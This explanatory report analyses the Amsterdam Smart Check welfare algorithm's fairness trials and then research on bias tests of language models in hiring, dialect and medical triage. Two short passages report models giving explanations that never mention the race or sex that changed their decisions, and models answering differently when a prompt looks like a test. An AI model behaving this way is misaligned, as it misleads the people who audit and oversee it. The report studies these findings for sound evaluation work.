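When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written with MIT Technology Review. The city wanted its algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's initial check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigated.

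The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score by combining the contributions of the features, so staff can see why a score is high. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

The developers left out nationality, sex and age. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) describes using such information as a common cause of bias, but leaving it out is not enough to prevent bias, as the hospital algorithm showed. If migrants move more often, for example, a model that counts addresses will tend to give them different scores. Seeing how each feature affected one applicant's score does not reveal such differences between groups.

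The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had already picked these cases out as suspicious, so the records were a poor sample of ordinary applicants. Over half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could have learned to do the same. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, cites the Dutch student finance agency, whose staff chose students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

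### Four measures that disagree

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The table scales them to 1,000 people in each group and rounds the counts.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 346 of 1,000 (34.6%) | 530 of 1,000 (53.0%) |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 137 of 346 (39.6%) | 177 of 530 (33.3%) |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 137 of 1,000 (13.7%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.7%) |
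| False positive rate | 137 of 530 (25.9%) | 177 of 403 (43.9%) |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. If the city had judged the model only by how often its flags were wrong, it could have concluded that Dutch applicants needed protection.

The measures give different results partly because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of people whose applications were judged worth investigating. The figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both are close to the rate in the training records and far above the 7% of applications that caseworkers normally flagged.

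Amsterdam chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in each group. An unnecessary investigation can be distressing, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Staff can also calculate the chosen measure by checking only the flagged applications, whereas for a false positive rate they also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

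However, equal shares can leave innocent people in one group at greater risk. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and 38% of such non-Dutch applicants. The difference is much smaller when few people in either group need investigating. With base rates of 5% and 10%, the figures would be 15.8% and 16.7%.

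Pfohl and colleagues showed that real differences between groups can also explain part of a gap. Amsterdam could have compared applicants with similar finances, but someone would still have had to decide whether those finances were a fair reason to investigate.

### The trial without consequences, and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried out the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

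The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before replacing people with an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Records normally count equally in training. Reweighting makes some count more and others less, so that the label is no longer linked to the trait. For each combination of trait and label, the usual formula divides the number of records expected if the two were unrelated by the actual number. In this invented example, each group has 500 people, and half of all records are labeled "worth investigating".

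| Group and label | Actual records | Records if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 250 records with each label. The model is then less likely to give a high score for a feature that mainly indicates a non-Western nationality. The method removes the link between group and label whether it came from prejudiced caseworkers or from a real difference between the groups, because nobody can tell which it was from the records alone.

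The correction seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check, for almost all sensitive characteristics the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did.

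A council of benefit recipients and their representatives had asked the city to stop the project in March 2022, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, warned that balancing the results by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment for, for example, migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

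### What the impossibility results rule out

The correction also widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, but the mathematical result is narrower than that claim.

A formula published by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017 connects several of the measures:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

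Here p is the group's base rate, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a model has 60% precision and a 50% true positive rate for both groups. If their base rates are 47% and 60%, their false positive rates must be about 30% and 50%. When base rates differ, a model that correctly flags some people can equalise precision, true positive rates and false positive rates only if it wrongly flags nobody.

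Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for risk scores. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, such as 30%, that share of each group turns out positive.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in every group.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in every group.

A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or every prediction is perfect.

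Other combinations are possible. Even with base rates of 47% and 60%, a model could flag 30% of each group and be wrong about 40% of the people it flags in each. It would then wrongly flag 12% of each group. Three of the four measures in the Amsterdam table would be equal, and only the false positive rates would differ.

The results also don't mean that narrowing one gap must widen another. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and a developer improves the model's predictions for Group B by finding better information about that group.

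| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 240 | 120 |
| Share flagged | 17% | 36% | 28% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 53% | 67% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The gap between the groups narrows on all three measures, from 19 to 11 points for the share flagged, from 14 to 10 for the share of wrong flags, and from 20 to 5 for the false positive rate. The gaps cannot all disappear. Reweighting gives a model no new information about anyone, which makes a trade-off more likely. The trade-off in Amsterdam was real, but it resulted from applying this correction to this data.

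### What happened in the pilot

The city then used the corrected model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, gives April to August. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but nobody did.

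When the model flagged an application, an employee first went through a checklist of six questions, such as whether the model's three most important pieces of data clearly indicated a problem. The city introduced the checklist to stop staff from looking only for evidence that the model was right. If the employee agreed with the flag, an investigator examined the application, and someone else made the final decision.

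Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In most of Lighthouse Reports' comparisons, the bias ran in the opposite direction from the first trial.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and that the model was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. The city concluded in its evaluation that the model performed better than the old process and produced fewer false positives. The model is hard to compare with the old process because, according to Lighthouse Reports, it had fully replaced the caseworkers' first look, leaving no caseworker decisions from the same period.

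The city official responsible for welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out bias. Members of the project team had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

### How much of the result could be chance

For a rough estimate, suppose half the pilot's applicants were women and half of its 408 flags were wrong, which is close to the city's past experience with investigations. A 22% difference would then mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men, or 14.2% and 11.6%. If the model treated women and men alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The gap would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if more than about three-quarters of the flags were wrong.

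The gap by nationality is harder to judge. If 30% of applicants were not Dutch, the model would have had to wrongly flag Dutch applicants about a third more often than others for the difference to be statistically significant. Lighthouse Reports describes the difference as substantial, so it may well have been real.

The city shared results for eight ways of dividing applicants, including three age limits and two definitions of parenthood. Eight independent tests of a fair model would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant gap. Several reversals at once are less likely to be due to chance, but these comparisons are not independent. If parents in the pilot were mostly women, a few unlucky cases could affect the results for both sex and parenthood.

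### Other explanations for the reversal

The threshold was probably too low. The model learned from records in which about half of the people were worth investigating, so its scores were too high for a population in which few were. If only 7% of applicants were worth investigating and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9% chance that an applicant was worth investigating. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The true share may be higher than 7%, because caseworkers may have missed some errors, but the difference between the training records and the applicants can explain why the model flagged 26% of applications.

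It is less clear that the threshold explains the reversed bias. Lighthouse Reports treats the two as separate problems. But gaps between groups can change with the threshold, as they did for the police facial recognition software. The city could have tested this without new data by using the pilot's scores to recalculate the gaps at higher thresholds.

The applicants may also have changed. The first trial covered almost a full year, and the pilot, which took place more than a year later, covered a few months. Distribution shift can involve applicants' circumstances, the share of applications with errors, or the connection between the two. Weerts notes that a change in law or policy can make past decisions a poor guide to new ones. But a shift can reverse a gap between groups only if it affects the groups differently. A general rise in applicants' savings would not reverse the gap if it changed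 everyone's scores by the same amount.

The checklist may have changed how staff judged the flags. A flag counted as wrong if a person decided that the application did not need investigating. If staff found reasons to investigate migrants more readily than Dutch applicants, fewer of the migrants' flags would have counted as wrong, and the model would have appeared biased against Dutch applicants even if it treated everyone alike. The same prejudice could explain why the caseworkers' own mistakes seemed to fall more heavily on Dutch nationals. A second reviewer who could not see applicants' names or nationalities could have checked a sample of these decisions.

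The correction may have caused some of the new gaps. It dealt only with nationality, and a model that relies less on features linked to nationality has to rely more on others, which may be linked to sex or parenthood. This could explain the gap between women and men. It can't explain the reversal by nationality by itself, because the corrected model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally before the pilot. But if the link between nationality and errors had weakened since then, the correction would have been too strong.

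Running both versions of the model on the pilot applications would help separate these explanations. If the original version was also biased against Dutch applicants there, the reweighting was not the main cause. Staff would have to review the applications that only the original version flagged, since nobody had checked those in the same way. On the evidence available, the threshold is a good explanation for the number of flags, and chance is a plausible one for the gap between women and men, but the cause of the reversal by nationality is unknown.

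### Whether the testing failed

The pilot can count as a success for testing in stages. The trial without consequences found a large bias against migrants before it could harm anyone, and the city stopped the pilot after fewer than 1,600 applications. If the city had introduced the model permanently after the second bias test, the excess flags could have affected many more people.

However, some of the problems were avoidable. The developers knew that the training records had a much higher share of suspicious cases than ordinary applications. The first trial used almost a year of real applications, so it could have shown roughly how many the model would flag at 0.56. The city also ran the pilot with too few applications to determine whether the model was biased. It would have needed about 5,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14.2% and 11.6%. At the pilot's pace,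 another year would have brought in between 3,800 and 6,300, depending on which dates are correct.

The city required bias to be ruled out with certainty, which no number of applications could have done. Çapkurt points out that this is never possible, and says the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. Before a pilot begins, a city could set the largest gap it would accept and work out how many cases it needs to detect a gap of that size. It could then reach a decision even if the results were politically awkward.

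Stopping the model also meant returning to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to them was a decision too. De Zwart thought the model's whole purpose was mistaken and suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Its mistakes would probably do less harm, since a person wrongly selected would be offered unnecessary help instead of being investigated.

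### Better trials and monitoring

A trial in which staff do not act on the model's advice is the safest way to see how the model handles real applications. Its results are more useful if staff also review a random sample of the applications the model did not flag, which shows how many errors it misses. The reviewers should not know which applications the model flagged. The trial still cannot show how staff will respond to the model's advice once they have to act on it.

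A pilot can measure that response, and it can fairly compare the model with caseworkers if the city randomly assigns each application to one or the other. Both then get similar applicants in the same months, so a change in the population affects them equally. But each receives only half the applications, so the pilot has to run longer.

Random checks provide evidence that doesn't depend on whom anyone suspected. When staff investigate only the people a model or a caseworker has flagged, they find errors mostly in those groups, and a model trained on the results will flag the same groups again. After the pilot, Amsterdam decided to try adding random checks to its usual ones to see whether the usual ones were affected by bias, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council. But most people checked at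 random have done nothing wrong. If 7% of applications need investigating, the city would check about 930 people unnecessarily in a random sample of 1,000. A brief look at the paperwork would be less intrusive than a home visit.

Monitoring after release can detect some failures quickly. Caseworkers would have flagged about 7 of the first 100 applications in the pilot, and the model probably flagged about 26. That difference is far too large to be chance, and staff could have noticed it before finishing any investigations. But detecting a gap of a few points between women and men takes thousands of applications, and staff first have to find out which flags were wrong.

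Checking for bias repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a city tests the accumulating results five times at the usual 5% level, a fair model has about a 14% chance of failing at least once. As with tests of many groups, a stricter standard for each check reduces false alarms but makes a real bias slower to detect. Amsterdam's welfare department also lacks some of the records it would need for these checks, because it does not ask applicants about their religion or origin.

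## Language models pass simple bias tests and fail realistic ones

A paired test compares a system's responses to two copies of the same CV or patient note that differ only in a name or a demographic word. Because the tester supplies the demographic information, the test can check for bias even when nobody has recorded people's race, sex or religion. The method suits language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they accept any text and answer within seconds.

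The result of a bias test can depend on what else the prompt contains. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that leading models treated candidates almost equally in simple hiring prompts. When the prompts included details such as a description of the company, the same models favoured Black candidates and women by up to 12 percentage points.

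### How a paired test works

Economists developed the method of sending out fictitious CVs to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent such CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a similar experiment on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 real American job advertisements and asked each model whether it would offer the applicant a phone interview, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

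The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Pairs with the same answer reveal nothing about the direction of a bias, so the significance test, called McNemar's test, uses only the other two counts:

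χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

With b = 953 and c = 443, the result is about 186. If the names had no effect on the model's output, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Pairing also reduces the number of CVs a tester needs. If about 6% of pairs get different answers, as they did here, a tester needs roughly 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. With unrelated applicants, the same chance would require about 9,800 from each group if the model accepted half of them.

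Many language models can give different answers to the same prompt because they generate words partly at random. Gao and colleagues turned this randomness off. A tester who leaves it on should also repeat identical prompts, with the name unchanged, to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

A paired test shows only whether a model reacts to the detail that the tester changed, so a model can pass and still select one group less often. Pymetrics's hiring models would have passed a test that changed names or race, because their formula used neither.

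### What newer models do

None of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, released from 2024 to April 2026, significantly favoured White names over Black names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

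The bias in OpenAI's models had reversed by 2024, when GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected the original bias and then improved, but they did not test this explanation.

Models of a similar age can also differ in how biased they are. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found 29 significant differences linked to candidates' names in one model, Nemotron, and none in three others. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. An employer therefore cannot rely on a test of someone else's model, or of an earlier version of its own.

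### How realistic details brought the bias back

Karvonen and Marks started with tests from earlier research, including real CVs from IT workers with the names changed. Every prompt also told the model, in one of four wordings, not to discriminate. Under these conditions, the gaps were close to zero in the commercial models and under 2 points in four open models, which anyone can download.

The researchers then made the prompts more like an employer's by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

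Adding details about Meta, the owner of Facebook, to the prompt widened the gap between Black and White candidates from 2 points to 11 in the open model Mistral Small. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. The clear gaps all favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

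It is unclear why the added details had this effect. Meta's page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks removed them and reran the test, but the gaps stayed about as large. Acceptance rates may be part of the reason. If a model accepts 98% of one group, the other group can be at most 2 points ahead. A gap can also be hard to see when a model rejects almost everyone, and Claude 4 Sonnet rejected so many candidates under the top-10% rule that the researchers had to use an older version for that test. Testers should therefore report the acceptance rate as well as the gap.

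The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or sex changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either. A recruiter who read one explanation at a time would have seen only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting someone.

### What reduced the gaps

Stronger instructions did not solve the problem, since the gaps appeared with all four wordings. Removing names would not be enough either. When Karvonen and Marks took the names off the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni group, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

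Editing the models' internal calculations worked much better. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for short texts about Black people and for similar texts about White people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, along which the numbers vary with race. As the model read a CV, they adjusted each list of numbers, v, with this formula:

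v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the list's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose texts about Black people average 2 on this scale and texts about White people average 6. The formula moves every list to 4 without changing the rest of its content. The researchers made the same adjustment for sex.

After the edit, the gaps in the open models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked for the college names, though the researchers had derived the direction from quite different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

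The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could test it only on open models, and an employer that rents a commercial model cannot use it. It also removes only the traits someone has chosen, so an employer worried about age or disability would need to find a direction for each and test the result.

The hiring tests still differed a lot from real recruitment. Most lacked a detailed job description, and they compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Gaps at a real employer could be larger or smaller than those in the study.

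### What indirect questions find

The acceptable answer to a direct question about a stereotype is easy to recognise. One widely used test, BBQ, includes questions that give too little information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 98% of these questions correctly.

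The researchers then adapted a psychological test of associations. They gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group names beside each. The bias score is the share of the words given to the first group that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means that every word fits the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" beside seven others, five in science and mathematics. The score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

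Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four open models based on Meta's LLaMA. Across the models, they found significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. The strongest results need some caution. GPT-4 matched every pleasant word in one list with "white" and every unpleasant word with "black", but these words also name colours, and "black" appears in many negative English phrases. The bias was weaker, though still present, when the test used African names.

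In a second test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which role each should take. GPT-4 more often suggested a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's. These biases were smaller than those in the word test. Because the format forces a choice, bias appears only as a pattern across many answers.

Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Bai and colleagues asked models to divide two jobs between two people, while Karvonen and Marks asked about one candidate at a time. A developer who tried only one of these formats could draw the wrong conclusion about whom a model disadvantages.

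Race can also enter a prompt through the way someone writes. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The researchers prompted each model to describe the writer and measured how likely it was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

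When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". When given text in African American English, they produced only negative ones, such as "lazy". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When defendants were described as murderers, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

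These figures show that the dialect changed the models' answers, but they do not predict court sentences, because no court would try someone on the evidence of one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

Training aimed at direct questions may not reduce bias against African American English. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. GPT-3.5, which was trained this way, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, which was not trained this way. But the two models' responses to the dialect were not significantly different. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites later evidence that the programs developers use to rate answers during training often give lower scores to text in African American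 English.

Dialect bias has not disappeared, although the models in both studies are now old and the hiring results show how quickly a bias can change. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger when a model compared two writers than when it judged each alone. The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialect, whereas earlier research had suggested that naming it makes models more careful.

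### Whether standard tests predict bias in real tasks

Developers often report a lower score on a standard bias test as an improvement. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such scores predict bias in longer, more realistic writing. The standard test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to come next. The paper compared this test with three writing tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a description of an imaginary user of a product, and an exercise for people learning English.

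Each task received three scores: distance from equality, overall lean towards men, and stereotyping. Suppose a model makes 90% of its nurses women and 90% of its mechanics men. Its distance from equality is 0.8 for each job, its overall lean towards men is zero, and its stereotype score is 0.8. If it instead makes 90% of both the nurses and the mechanics men, its distance from equality is still 0.8, but its lean towards men is 0.8 and its stereotype score is zero.

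The table shows how closely the standard test's ranking of seven models matched each task's ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Task | Distance from equality | Lean towards men | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Imaginary users | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

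The average correlation is 0.12. The model that scored as least biased on the standard test was not the least biased in the realistic task in any of the nine comparisons. But with only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Picking models at random would also fail in all nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. The results give developers no reason to trust the standard test, but they do not prove that it is useless.

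Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another either. Across all nine models in the study, the average correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A publisher that uses a model to write bedtime stories therefore has to test it for bias on that task. The researchers studied only bias involving men, women and occupations, so standard tests may work better for other kinds of bias.

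Some evidence suggests that models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that test-like wording made six open models use "they" more and "he" less, though the wording could have this effect without the models recognising a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced a different kind of bias, the influence of a model's own values on its answers.

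### When several models decide together

Some developers of medical software now have several copies of a model discuss a case before giving an answer, in the hope that the group will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also removes bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from an American hospital database and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of the same model each chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The copies then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers.

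The researchers tested five models in four arrangements, running each combination three times. Copies of a model could read all the others' answers, only their two neighbours' answers, or only the answer of the copy before them, or they communicated through a central copy. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team's decisions were more urgent on average when the patient was Black than when the same patient was White. There was no difference in the other three.

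The gaps were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 equals moving five patients in every 100 up one level. The 60 runs reused the same cases and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments. But all five models showed a gap in the same direction even before any discussion. When the patient's race was changed, Meta's Llama, for example, rated the Black version more urgent in 99 comparisons and the White version more urgent in 11.

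A paired test on a single copy would therefore have found the bias, but common checks would have missed it. Each decision looked reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the patient. Accuracy, measured against the triage level in the hospital's records, was nearly the same for Black and White patients. The researchers also asked two of the models for written reasons, and none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

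Even a paired test on each member does not reveal how large the team's gap will be. The table gives four of the 20 combinations.

| Model | Arrangement | Gap before discussion | Gap in the team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Each reads the one before | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| Mistral | Everyone reads everyone | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Mistral | Through a central copy | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| Phi-4 | Through a central copy | 0.031 | 0.042 |

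A group that decides by majority vote can enlarge or shrink the gap in how its members treat patients. Suppose each of five members has a 60% chance of calling a Black patient urgent and a 50% chance of calling a White patient urgent. If they vote independently, the majority will call the Black patient urgent 68% of the time and the White patient 50% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. If each member's chances are instead 20% and 10%, the majority's chances are about 6% and 1%, and the gap shrinks to 5 points. Real teams discuss cases instead of voting independently, which makes the result even harder to predict. Some of the changes in the table may also be due to chance, since there were only 120 cases.

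Discussion can create a gap that no copy of the model showed alone. When the copies communicated through a central one, they began to favour men in deciding who needed a scan. This gap had disappeared by the final decision, so it did not affect the simulated patients, but testing each copy alone would not have found it.

Telling the final step to be fair, or removing race from its input, hardly changed the gap, because race had already influenced the triage levels that the copies passed on. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. When Wang and colleagues instead gave each copy a different version of the patient and had all five compare answers, the difference between copies given a Black patient and those given a White one fell by 67% to 94%.

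A simpler remedy was to leave race out of the notes. This necessarily removed the gap, and it hardly changed accuracy. It may fail if other details in real notes reveal race, as college names did in the hiring tests.

### Whether more urgent care is a disadvantage

Different treatment is not necessarily worse. Patients with a more urgent triage level see a doctor sooner, and the models tended to underestimate urgency. In four of the five models, the shift brought decisions about Black patients slightly closer to the level in the hospital's records, which may have been an improvement for those patients.

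Wang and colleagues still regard it as harmful, because care should depend on what patients need. Unnecessary urgency can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions. It also takes up beds and staff, so an advantage for one patient in a crowded emergency department can delay care for another.

The records cannot fully show who was treated better, because the staff who chose the original triage levels may have been biased too. A better test would compare the decisions with what happened to the patients afterwards. The disadvantage is clearer in hiring, because when two people with the same CV compete for one interview, favouring either reduces the other's chance of getting it.

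### Why general-purpose models are hard to test before release

Unlike a company that builds a model to read chest X-rays, the developer of a language model doesn't know in advance what inputs the model will get or what it will have to decide. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can set one standard of fairness for such a model in advance, because fairness depends on how people use it. An impact ratio, for example, makes sense for choosing whom to interview, but not for writing a bedtime story.

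Testers also cannot try every prompt an employer might write. Karvonen and Marks used four instructions against bias, three companies and two ways of answering, and varied whether the job was highly selective. Testing every combination would take 48 tests for each model. At 1,100 pairs per test, the model would have to give more than 100,000 answers. A tester could collect that many, but they would cover only a tiny part of the possible prompts.

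A test result can also become out of date. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier may replace the model, or a company may edit its prompt or the documents the model uses, while the rest of the software stays the same. Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after such changes. For a hiring tool, the tests could use a few thousand paired CVs, plus new examples so that developers do not tune the tool to the old ones.

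Raman and colleagues divide the work between the company that supplies a model and the organisations that build it into their products. The supplier should study how its training choices affect fairness and disclose whom it supplies. Each organisation should test the model in its own setting, because it knows the prompts and the people affected. This division is sensible, but a small employer may lack the staff for testing. Both sides may also have a legal reason to act. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which supplies screening software, must face a class action alleging bias by race, sex and age.

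### Tests on real and simulated conversations

Testers can make bias tests more realistic by starting from what people actually ask. Lum and colleagues suggest using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A company can also copy requests its own product has received, change a name or a few words, and compare the answers without affecting the people who made the requests.

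Conversations are harder to pair than CVs. If the model's first answers differ, a real person would reply differently to each, so the two conversations soon have little in common. A tester can compare only the first answers, or continue both conversations and compare the final advice. The second approach is closer to real use but needs many more examples, because conversations can also diverge by chance.

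Privacy limits how testers can use real conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and may not expect anyone to reuse what they wrote. Removing identifying details protects users, but it can also remove the names and ways of speaking that a bias test needs. A company rarely knows a user's race, and guessing it from a name or dialect creates more sensitive data, which may be wrong.

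Wang and colleagues built their cases from anonymised records and ran every model on their own computers, so no patient information went to an outside company. They therefore could not test commercial models available only through their suppliers. A supplier could instead run researchers' tests on its own records and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

Simulated conversations avoid most of these problems. A second language model plays the user, and the tester can produce thousands of conversations in which only the user's name or dialect differs. But like synthetic patients, simulated users may be least realistic for small groups. A model asked to write in African American English may produce a caricature, and the test would then measure the tested model's response to the caricature. Testers can check for this by asking speakers of the dialect to review a sample,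 or by comparing the results with those from a few real conversations whose writers agreed to take part.
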